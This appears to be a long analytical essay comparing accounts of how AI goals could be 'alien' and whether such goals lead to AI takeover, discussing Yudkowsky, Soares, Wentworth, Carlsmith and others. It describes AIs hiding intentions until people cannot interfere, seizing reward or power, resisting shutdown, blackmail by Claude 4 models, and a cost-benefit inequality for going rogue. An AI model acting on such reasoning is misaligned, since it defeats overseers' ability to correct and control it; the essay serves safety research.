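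In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares return to extraterrestrials and suggest why an AI might lack kindness. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model. The part of the brain that does this is connected to our own feelings, so we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI can't start by using itself as a model, because it is quite unlike the people it has to learn about. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about creatures unlike themselves. They still think such kindness is much more likely in an alien society than in an AI that nobody had managed to make kind.

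The difference they describe is closest to strange weighting. Kindness is a familiar value, and the AI could understand it perfectly well while giving it no weight. They argue from how an AI thinks to what it values, but they justify this step by claiming that sympathy grew out of a particular way of predicting others. Their comparison with robot arms is weaker. A robot arm works without blood, so an AI could presumably be very capable without kindness. But developers are trying to make AIs kind, whereas nobody is trying to put blood into robot arms, so the comparison can't show that developers will fail.

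### Alien thoughts

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Its most quoted line about strangeness is item 33. In the version hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky writes that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use" and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The item belongs to a group about the difficulty of seeing what goes on inside an AI. His example is that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, and that its thoughts probably wouldn't translate well even if we could see them, but he doesn't discuss what GPT-3 wants.

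The goals discussed earlier in the list are easy to describe. According to item 19, current methods can at best aim an AI at its own inputs or reward, and a powerful AI with that aim might kill everyone to control its reward button forever. According to item 20, people who rate AI answers make regular, predictable mistakes, so an AI that learned to maximise their ratings would learn to exploit those mistakes. Both goals are cases of foreign content and resemble goals that researchers have since trained into language models.

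Item 21 gives a reason for treating thoughts and goals differently. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Training doesn't similarly correct a goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere, and Yudkowsky writes that the choice of goal has "unbounded degrees of freedom". This argument implies that a capable AI should come to agree with us about the facts, while its goals could be almost anything. The argument doesn't require the AI to have strange concepts. It is still compatible with item 33, because two minds can agree about the facts and sort them into different categories, as the AI that studied early deaths did.

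The version on MIRI's website may have encouraged readers to merge alien goals with alien thoughts. Its newer introduction explains the danger with a paperclip maximiser, so readers encounter an alien goal on the first page, thirty-three items before they reach alien thoughts. The original post opened with a preamble for readers who already knew the basic ideas, and pointed others to a different introduction.

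The best-known picture of an alien AI, a crude drawing of two language models as shoggoths, also shows something other than a goal. An X user who posts as Tetraspace shared it on the last day of 2022. Shoggoths come from H. P. Lovecraft's 1936 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, in which an ancient extraterrestrial race makes these shapeless creatures to serve as slaves. They imitate whatever organs a task requires and eventually help to destroy their makers' civilisation, though Lovecraft gives them no clear motive. In the drawing, the left shoggoth is labelled "GPT-3", and the right one, which wears a smiling mask, is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings and helps to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant.

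According to *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a visual shorthand for "something inhuman and incomprehensible". The phrase describes how little people understand a language model and leaves open whether the model wants anything.

Goujon and Ricci, in *Shoggoth with Smiley Face* (2024), analysed 1,271 posts on X to study how people used the image. The comparison between AI and shoggoths dates from 2015, when a Google program was producing pictures full of eyes and melted animals, and at first it was only about appearances. Tetraspace's drawing replied to a post that called GPT-3 a mirror, so on one reading the monster reflects the people who wrote GPT-3's training text. A coloured version followed in January 2023, around the time of an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander stressed that language models and people have much in common, since both are prediction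 engines shaped by feedback. In February another artist labelled three parts of the creature with the three stages of a chatbot's training, and teachers began to use the picture as a diagram.

The mask in the shoggoth drawing suggests that somebody is wearing it. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay on his disagreement with Yudkowsky, one reader argued that an AI asked to play Abraham Lincoln is really a shoggoth pretending to be Lincoln, so Lincoln's kindness is a poor guide to what it will do. Another replied that an actor can play a murderer without any urge to kill, by working from a rough model of how murderers behave, and that an AI could play a kind person in the same way. The comparison with an actor works well for behaviour, but an actor also has wishes apart from the roles they play, and the drawing doesn't show that a language model does.

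### Having a concept and aiming at it

Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* makes the most explicit link from strange concepts to strange goals. A "delta" is a small difference between two people's beliefs that accounts for most of their other disagreements. Two weather models that differ in a single number, for example, can give different forecasts for rain, wind and temperature. Wentworth proposes that the delta between him and Yudkowsky is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at much the same concepts. He cites item 33 as evidence.

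He then considers a deliberately oversimplified case in which human concepts can't be translated into the AI's at all. Nobody can give such an AI human values. Nor can anyone get it to follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent what they mean. If it cares about "humans", it cares about some category of its own. Its goals will diverge from ours as it gains power, and because it can foresee this, it has a reason to hide its intentions until people can no longer interfere. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be a reasonable estimate in such a world.

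This is a missing concept in the full sense, with a goal built from it. But even if the premise is true, it doesn't follow that the goals must diverge, because, as with "schmonesty", the AI may never meet a case where its concept and ours give different answers. Wentworth concedes that the realistic version is milder, in that a good translation would exist but would be so long in the AI's terms that training would need great precision to find it.

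In reply, Yudkowsky separated two problems that the essay had combined. The first is whether an AI's concepts match ours, which he expected to depend on the kind of concept. The second is whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in *any* direction its builders choose. He doubted that it could, even if the AI had a suitable concept for that direction, and he guessed that more of the disagreement was about this second problem.

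Wentworth doubts this because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim an AI reliably either. He puts his hope in other methods, such as finding the part of a network that searches for plans and directly giving it a new target. He thinks his disagreement with more optimistic researchers, such as Quintin Pope, is about our ability to aim AIs.

Wentworth and Yudkowsky agree that an AI could share all our concepts and still end up with the wrong goal. The hospital system whose goal is discharge forms may have an excellent concept of recovery, which it uses to predict when a patient will be fit to leave. Wentworth's method might redirect that system from forms to recovery. It couldn't do this for a system with no concept of recovery, because there would be nothing to redirect it to. A developer can't tell from Item 33 which of these two systems they have. Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is the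 clearest statement in this literature that the two are different.

### Squirrels and beavers

By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were describing messier goals. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they think it fairly likely that an AI on the way to superintelligence would have "lots of shallow drives a little like a squirrel". It would then inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals".

A squirrel that hoards nuts because it wants to hoard nuts is a good example of foreign content. It doesn't need to achieve anything beyond the hoarding. Studies suggest that squirrels lose more than 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them.

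A footnote in the same essay describes beavers, which illustrate a different kind of alien goal. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. An animal that wanted an intact dam would plug the silent leaks too. The beaver has a context-bound drive, which the sound triggers. A hospital AI like the squirrel would pursue discharge forms wherever it worked, while one like the beaver might pursue them only when a particular phrase appeared on the screen.

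Yudkowsky and Soares say that these shallow drives are only one way training could go wrong, because even an AI without them could learn a proxy for the intended goal from ambiguous data.

Carlsmith points out that evolution could not have made our ancestors aim at spreading their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. A language model, by contrast, learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean from human text before most of the training that shapes its behaviour. It might know what honesty is without caring about it, but training can draw on the concept. This weakens the squirrel comparison, especially as a reason to expect proxies far from anything the developers had in mind. It weakens the beaver comparison less, since a model can know exactly what honesty is and still be honest only when some cue is present.

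### Expecting less strangeness

The economist Robin Hanson has long thought that AIs won't be so different from us. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Hanson predicts that AIs will be "designed and evolved to think and act roughly like humans", because they will have to fit into social roles that people created. He expects laws and incentives to restrain them, as they restrain people. He therefore doubts that AIs would fill the universe with paperclips, and sees much of the fear of AI as prejudice against outsiders.

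Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have human values. The discharge-form system fitted into the hospital so well that staff gave it excellent ratings, even though it didn't have human values.

Hanson's other, stronger argument is that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and accident rather than careful thought, and would keep changing without AI. People many generations from now might have values that look as pointless to us as making paperclips. If so, "alien" could describe our descendants as well as AIs. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't make strange AIs any better, and that someone who cares how the future goes could reasonably worry about both the AIs and the descendants.

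Carlsmith's essay on how to treat agents with different values also questions the usual picture of misaligned AIs, observing that they often resemble utilitarians who want to maximise one odd thing. In principle, the worry also covers an AI that wants to cure cancer, or one with a jumble of proxies left over from training, but the stories tend to end with one small pattern repeated across the universe.

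He adds that the oddness of the pattern isn't what makes such an AI want to kill people. A utilitarian with enough power and no other moral principles could also find a better use for the atoms in human bodies. People are safe from most of their neighbours, even the eccentric ones, because those neighbours give some weight to what other people want. An AI could have or lack this restraint whether its favourite object is bizarre or ordinary.

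### Alien as a failure to generalise

In the 2025 essay on human-like motives, Carlsmith proposes judging how alien an AI is by its behaviour. Developers have had some success in getting AIs to behave well on inputs unlike those in training, and Carlsmith writes that this kind of success is effectively what being human-like "consists in". On this view, if the AI isn't faking good behaviour and the developers have scored it accurately, an alien AI is mainly one that fails to generalise as a more human-like system would.

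In this sense, a hospital AI of any of the four kinds becomes alien when its behaviour departs from what a good doctor would do, whatever the reason. The one that follows a nameless pattern counts as human-like as long as the pattern coincides with recovery. The one that would trade lives for comfort counts as human-like until it has to choose between them, and the one that wants forms counts as human-like until the ward fills up.

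The system with context-bound drives is harder to classify. Suppose staff in billing had rated it only on speed. Training would then have rewarded its haste there, so the system would have generalised correctly and the mistake would be in the ratings. Carlsmith sets such errors aside as a separate problem. But if nobody had rated its work in billing and it behaved differently there, the same haste would be a failure to generalise.

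The definition also conflicts with the one in the essay's first footnote, under which a true paperclip maximiser is human-like. Judged by its behaviour, the maximiser becomes alien as soon as it can make more paperclips by behaving badly.

The definition based on behaviour is more useful for testing, because developers can put a system into new situations and see what it does. Carlsmith thinks a similar test, such as offering our distant ancestors contraceptives, would have shown that they didn't care about spreading their genes as such. The definition is less useful for predicting the next failure. A doctor who learns only that the hospital's AI "generalised badly" doesn't know whether to watch for crowded wards, painful treatments or a change of software.

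### The texts side by side

| Text | Date | How it describes the AI | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's posts on possible minds | 2008 | Human minds are a tiny cluster among all possible minds | None in particular |
| Bostrom's paper and book | 2012, 2014 | Its motives could be less like ours than an extraterrestrial's | Foreign content |
| Item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI's version | 2022 | "utterly alien on a staggering scale" | Unfamiliar concepts and thinking, no goal |
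| Tetraspace's shoggoth drawing | 2022 | "something inhuman and incomprehensible" | Unfamiliar workings, no goal |
| Wentworth's account of Yudkowsky's view | 2024 | "fundamentally alien internal ontologies" | Missing concept, extended to goals |
| Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth | 2024 | Hard to point "in any builder-intended direction" | Any kind, with concepts treated separately |
| *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* | 2025 | "lots of shallow drives a little like a squirrel" | Foreign content and context-bound drives |
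| *Human Values Are Contingent* | 2025 | Unlikely to develop kindness by itself | Strange weighting |
| Carlsmith on human-like motives | 2025 | "complex tangle of strange alien drives" | Any kind that changes behaviour in new cases |

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes minds that lack just one human value, which would be another case of strange weighting. He has therefore described all four kinds of difference over the years, if his remarks about concepts count as remarks about goals.

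### From strange thinking to strange goals

Wentworth argued for this step, but people more often take it without noticing. The RLHF Book records that when a chatbot's usual persona slips, people read the moment as a glimpse of what lies underneath. One example is the bizarre way language models responded to odd strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp". Those responses show that a model processes text in an unhuman way, but they don't show what its underlying goals are.

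Carlsmith also gets a creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind" from the garbled reasoning texts that OpenAI and Apollo Research published, though he treats their meaning as an open question. Other work on those models found that the aim behind such language can be as ordinary as passing a test.

It is also unsafe to infer human-like goals from human-like thinking. Hanson's phrase "think and act roughly like humans" combines two predictions, and the second doesn't follow from the first. An AI could reason in clear English, using only human concepts, about how to achieve an alien goal such as getting more forms signed.

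### From many drives to one

In Carlsmith's reconstruction of the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs end up with what he calls a "tangle" of strange drives, and "what they most want" is a world without value to us. The wording in the passage he quotes from the book is a "huge mix of complicated preferences". Both versions start with many drives and end with one favourite outcome.

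Yudkowsky and Soares do offer a link. In a large mix, they argue, at least one preference is likely to be open-ended, so that the AI could always use a little more matter and energy to satisfy it. That makes the whole mix impossible to satisfy. A simple calculation shows why the size of the mix matters. If each drive has a 5% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of them is open-ended is

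1 − 0.95ⁿ

for n drives. With 40 drives this is about 87%, but with three it is only 14%. Carlsmith objects that the book gives no strong argument for expecting many. An AI might instead end up caring about a single thing, such as some odd relative of its reward.

Suppose an AI has 40 drives, and one is an endless appetite for completed forms that is active only in the billing system. The mix as a whole can never be satisfied, yet while the AI works on the ward, no active drive pushes it to get more forms. The drives would have to merge before the AI had a single favourite outcome. Reflection or further training might merge them, but the result could depend on which drive was dominant at the time. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligence would "wind up inheriting" its goals from earlier shallow drives, "inheriting" is shorthand for this whole process. If the process runs to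 the end and one drive displaces all the others, the result is Carlsmith's utilitarian with an odd favourite object.

### From imperfect to alien

Carlsmith finds an older and more general argument behind the one about alien drives. The older argument is the same except that it has "motivations that aren't exactly right" in place of "strange alien drives". If that version works, it makes no difference whether an AI's goal is bizarre or only slightly off, and "alien" just means "imperfect".

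People's values aren't exactly right by one another's standards either. Carlsmith notes that the usual reasons for thinking that small errors ruin everything would also apply to small differences between two humans, or between one person at two different ages. One could reply that AIs differ from us far more than we differ from each other, but that depends on how far an AI's goal is from ours and in what way, and calling the goal "imperfect" specifies neither.

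Yudkowsky doesn't always make this slide. In *AGI Ruin* he says he isn't asking for an AI with exactly human values, and that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". Later in MIRI's version of the list, he does call human values "too weird and complicated" to teach an AI at the first attempt. That is a reason to expect an AI's goals to differ from human values, but not to expect a difference of any particular size.

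Yudkowsky makes a separate argument for this in a comment that Carlsmith quotes, which explains why the 2025 book puts little emphasis on the old idea that losing one value would ruin the future. He thinks that with current technology "we're not likely to get that kind of close miss", such as an AI that cares about love, happiness and novelty but not music. He expects an AI whose goals look roughly right in training, but whose ideal world, once it has the power to create it, is nothing like what anyone hoped for. The hospital system that overvalues comfort could be a close miss or a distant one, depending on how heavily it weights comfort. The system that wants discharge forms is the kind he has in mind, since nobody can tell whether it wants forms or recovery until it is free to produce as many forms as it likes.

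## Does the argument from alien goals to catastrophe hold for every kind?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with current methods, the result will be a catastrophe. Carlsmith sets out their argument in four steps:

1. Training with anything like current methods produces AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high scores.
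2. What such an AI most wants is a world with basically no value to people.
3. A superintelligent AI could get what it most wants, because it could take over the world and then reshape it.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a world with basically no value to people.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are true. But whether strange drives lead an AI to want a worthless world depends on how the drives are strange.

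### Does human text make the drives less strange?

Carlsmith has doubts about the first step, partly because language models learn concepts such as honesty early on from human text. He adds that fairly simple training has produced assistants that mostly behave well. He also complains that people treat incidents like Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the lack of more such incidents as evidence that it is easier.

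Carlsmith observed in November 2025 that when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as being helpful, finishing a task, playing a role or surviving. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this pattern, since the agents' main motive was easy to understand. It also shows that an AI can do harm without an alien aim.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, from their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human text helps, but not much. They compare this to a million monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected, than the works of Shakespeare, but won't produce either. Similarly, they argue, human text makes an AI more likely to care about something like kindness, but it is still very unlikely to care about it in the right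 way. They cite chatbots that seem to work at keeping psychotic users psychotic as a sign that AIs don't simply pursue what we mean by our words.

The comparison to typing monkeys assumes that the target is tiny, and it makes training look more random than it is. Developers score an AI's behaviour and adjust it thousands of times, whereas the monkeys get no feedback on their typing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes, who is also pessimistic about alignment, lists the narrowness of the target among his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

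The target also doesn't have to be a complete list of human values. In a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could in principle build an AI motivated to do what they mean. They think it matters even more that the AI lets people correct their mistakes, though they doubt that current methods can achieve either. Human text could help with both, since an AI needs some idea of what people mean before it can aim to do it.

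### What each kind of AI would most want

Suppose the first step is true and the hospital's AI has a goal with foreign content, such as completed discharge forms. If its goal were to complete as many forms as possible, it would always have a use for more paper and energy, and people would be an obstacle, but it might need little of either resource if its goal were to complete one form for each patient.

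Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would stop once it had achieved its goal. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, they imagine one that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could still spend energy making even more sure that the car was red, and build defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. But this would require an AI that values every tiny gain in certainty, whereas a person who wants a red car is satisfied after looking at it once.

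A goal with a limit can still be deadly if the limit is high. An AI that wanted the resources of a few solar systems would start with Earth's, and might see people as a threat because they could build a rival AI. Sparing them would take very little of its resources, but Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that this doesn't mean it would do so. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would reduce its energy by about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and he won't give a stranger that much just because he can afford to.

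An AI would need some reason to spare people, but it might have one. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AIs could pick up enough concern for humanity from human text to let it survive, much as people would probably not let a civilisation of octopuses die out if saving it were easy and safe. People would then live on without being in charge. Many would call that a catastrophe, though it would not make the world worthless.

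If an AI's goal depends on a concept people lack, nobody can describe the world that would best satisfy it, so it is hard to show that this world would be worthless. Most possible arrangements of matter are worthless to people, but that doesn't show this one would be, because the AI's concept wasn't chosen at random. Training favoured it because it correlated with something people wanted.

A goal that nearly matches ours can still go badly wrong when an AI takes it to an extreme. Yudkowsky and Soares describe several AIs that care, in their own ways, about "free people getting what they want". One grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity to be destroyed. Another counts nearly all animals equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. These examples are illustrations rather than forecasts, and a missing concept mainly makes any forecast unreliable.

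With strange weighting, whether the argument holds depends largely on how quickly each good loses value as the AI gets more of it. In the earlier example with two goods, nearly equal weights led to disaster only when returns were constant. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* that the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. They cite a theorem about linear functions, which have constant returns, and add that many other problems are similar enough for the result to hold in practice.

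Carlsmith considers this argument far too imprecise to show that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless world. He also gives exceptions. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering could be quite content with a universe full of paperclips. An AI that gave some weight to what others want might leave room for them, though he shares the worry that this kindness would have to be of just the right sort.

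For context-bound drives, the argument needs the additional premise that the drives settle into a single favourite world. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect this. People notice conflicts among their desires and try to resolve them, and a sufficiently capable AI probably would too. If it could modify itself for long enough, it would probably reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences hardly change any more.

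An AI that modified itself would not drift towards human values, because it would judge each change by the preferences it already had. An AI that wanted to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall would approve of that desire because it leads to giant cheesecakes. It might even remove a drive that people like. If it had something like curiosity but no fondness for being curious, it could replace the impulse with a calculation of how useful new information would be.

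Yudkowsky and Soares also stress how much depends on chance. They know people who trace their adult outlook to a single thought at around age six, and they think a small twist in an AI's early reflections could be just as decisive. This makes the result hard to predict, which weakens any confident claim that it will be worthless. For example, an AI with competing drives for recovery and speed might end up more like a brusque doctor than a baker of giant cheesecakes.

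An AI might also choose not to modify itself. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. For example, an AI that can't be sure its improved version will share its goals faces much the same alignment problem as its developers did. The problem is worse for an AI with context-bound drives, because whichever drive is active during the editing could lead it to remove the others. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to improve themselves anyway, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Whether an AI would do so probably depends on how well it can check what a change would do to its goals.

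Drives that never settle can still do great harm. An AI running a country's power grid could cause a disaster while only one of these drives was active. But this route to catastrophe would differ from the one in the book, because the AI would not be working towards a favourite world.

### Refusing to seize power

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI pursuing a long-term goal that isn't exactly right would produce a nearly worthless world if it pursued the goal hard enough. But he argues that safety doesn't have to depend on the AI's long-term goals. Even an AI with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over, because it could do more good in control. To stay in charge, people need AIs that refuse to seize power, resist shutdown, or go rogue in other ways.

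Such a refusal is about the action itself. An AI that refuses to lie won't lie now, even if this will lead it to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants AIs to treat instructions in a similar way. An AI might work for years to make a company profitable, but only because its instructions require it. If the company told it to shut down, it would comply, even though profits would fall.

On Carlsmith's account, whether an AI goes rogue depends on four features of its motivation, along with the opportunities it has:

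- Satisfaction is how happy the AI is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- Inhibition is how averse it is to the actions that going rogue would require.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt.
- Ambition is how much it wants the power that success would bring.

A simple inequality can illustrate how these interact. Suppose the AI goes rogue if

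pG + (1 − p)F − I > S

Here p is the AI's chance of success, G and F are how much it values the outcomes of success and failure, I is its inhibition, and S is the value of its best legitimate option. A more ambitious AI has a higher G, and a more failure-averse one has a lower F.

If G is 100, F is 0, I is 10 and S is 60, the AI goes rogue only when its chance of success is above 70%. If inhibition (I) rises to 50, it won't go rogue even when success is certain. But if its goal is open-ended and G is 10,000, it will go rogue when its chance of success is just over 1%, even with the stronger inhibition. An AI with an open-ended goal is therefore much harder to restrain than one with a limited goal, unless its inhibition is very strong or its chance of success is tiny.

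Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have almost no downside for a superintelligence. In that case, one open-ended drive could be enough to motivate a takeover, because any benefit would outweigh the downside. If the downside is larger, they also need to show that the AI's other motives would not hold it back. A Lawfare review of their book also treats it as unsettled whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

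Developers can try to change each part of the inequality. Restricting what an AI can reach lowers p. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs the unintended things they want when these are cheap to provide, as long as the AIs aren't caught behaving dangerously. This would raise S, but an AI that also wanted to disempower its developers could then concentrate entirely on that. MacAskill, in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recommends training AIs to be very risk averse, paying them for their work and making it possible for people to sign credible contracts with them. A risk-averse AI would be less willing to gamble a secure income on a takeover that might fail.

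### Cats and instructions

Carlsmith argues that an AI with strange motives could still refuse reliably. He compares choosing a picture of a cat from a set of pictures with choosing an option that fits a common-sense reading of the AI's instructions. Image classifiers are good at the first task, even with new pictures, although they don't recognise cats the way humans do. He sees no difference in principle that would make the second task much harder, provided the training examples are accurate and the AI isn't deliberately misleading its developers.

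An AI with strange motives will behave oddly in some situations. This leads to catastrophe only if the AI actually meets such a situation, has a real chance to seize power in it, and responds by doing so. A hospital AI that starts writing its discharge letters in verse, for example, has generalised badly but puts nobody in danger.

Carlsmith thinks the book gives too little attention to this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but Carlsmith has not seen a similar argument that a slightly wrong refusal would lead to a takeover. He would like someone to work one out.

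### How refusal could fail

One possible argument is that an AI that plans searches for options, whereas a classifier only sorts the pictures people give it. Suppose the AI's rule against seizing power fails to recognise one forbidden plan in 10,000. If the AI considers ten forbidden plans, the rule will probably catch them all, but if it considers a million, the rule will let about a hundred through. If some of those serve the AI's goal better than any harmless plan, it will choose one of them.

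Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be in this position all the time. Nearly all the food people eat today, such as ice cream, would have been an extreme option for their distant ancestors. Similarly, a superintelligence would have so many new options that practically every choice it made would be extreme by the standards of its training.

Carlsmith replies that recognising a cat is easier than producing the most catlike image possible. Following a rule against lying is closer to recognition, because an honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. Even an AI that always took the most honest action, by its own odd idea of honesty, would not necessarily want to take over the world, he argues. But he concedes that small errors matter more when a rule has to restrain an AI that is pursuing something else, which is the case that worries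 his critics.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates how a powerful search can get around a rule, because each new rule removes one bad solution and leaves others. In its example, a person tries to get their mother out of a burning building with the Outcome Pump, a machine that resets time until the requested outcome occurs. The building explodes and throws her out. If the person adds a rule against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

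Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem. An AI with many ways to take over might find one that broke none of its rules, even if it was as scrupulous as the best humans. Making the rules absolute isn't an easy solution, because an AI that gave infinite weight to honesty might think only about reducing its chance of ever lying. He therefore expects the rules to have limited weight, enough to prevent a takeover but not so much that the AI becomes useless.

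The researcher Max Harms proposes a different solution in another interview with Wiblin. Asking an AI to cure cancer while staying under human control gives it conflicting aims, because it could cure more cancer if nobody could stop it. Harms would make staying under human control its only goal, so that no other aim would give it a reason to evade that control. But developers would still have to train that goal into it, and training could go wrong in any of the four ways. The table shows how each kind of difference could affect an AI's favourite world and its refusal to seize power.

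| Kind of difference | When its favourite world would be worthless to people | How its refusal to seize power could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign content | The goal is open-ended | It avoids only what sets off an alarm, so it acts when the alarm is disconnected |
| Missing concept | Its concept stops matching ours at the extreme | It avoids a category that only overlaps with seizing power |
| Strange weighting | Something people need gets almost no weight, or returns hardly diminish | It counts seizing power as bad, but worthwhile for enough comfort |
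| Context-bound drives | The drives settle on something worthless | It refuses in conversation but not when it acts through tools |

Context-bound drives fit the book's argument worst, since they may never give an AI a favourite world, but they directly threaten Carlsmith's reply. The Claude 4 models that resorted to blackmail had behaved well in chat. A refusal that depends on the setting does little good if it disappears where an AI could do the most harm.

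Carlsmith also acknowledges a different difficulty, which arises when people lack the concepts to understand an AI's motives. They then find it harder to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. Developers can test an AI in many harmless situations, but they can't safely give it a real opportunity to take over the world to see what it does.

Good behaviour in the harmless situations may therefore prove little. Soares argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI that mostly does what you want now might not do so at all if it became smarter. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay gives the example of an AI that cares only about reward. It would not be surprising if such an AI worked well until it could escape its developers' control and then stopped doing so. In reply to this general worry, Carlsmith suggests that developers could try to increase an AI's abilities only while it has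 no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. They could also keep checking a random sample of its work, so that it could never tell which tasks they would examine. These precautions would help against an AI that generalises badly by accident, but one that was deliberately hiding its aims could still pass the tests.

Carlsmith thinks relying on superintelligent AIs with strange drives would be extremely scary, and he doesn't want people to bet on it. He hopes that less powerful AIs, which follow instructions about as reliably as today's do, can help researchers find a better way to build the more powerful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is a better goal for now than one people would trust to run the universe, but they expect attempts to build a correctable AI to fail too.
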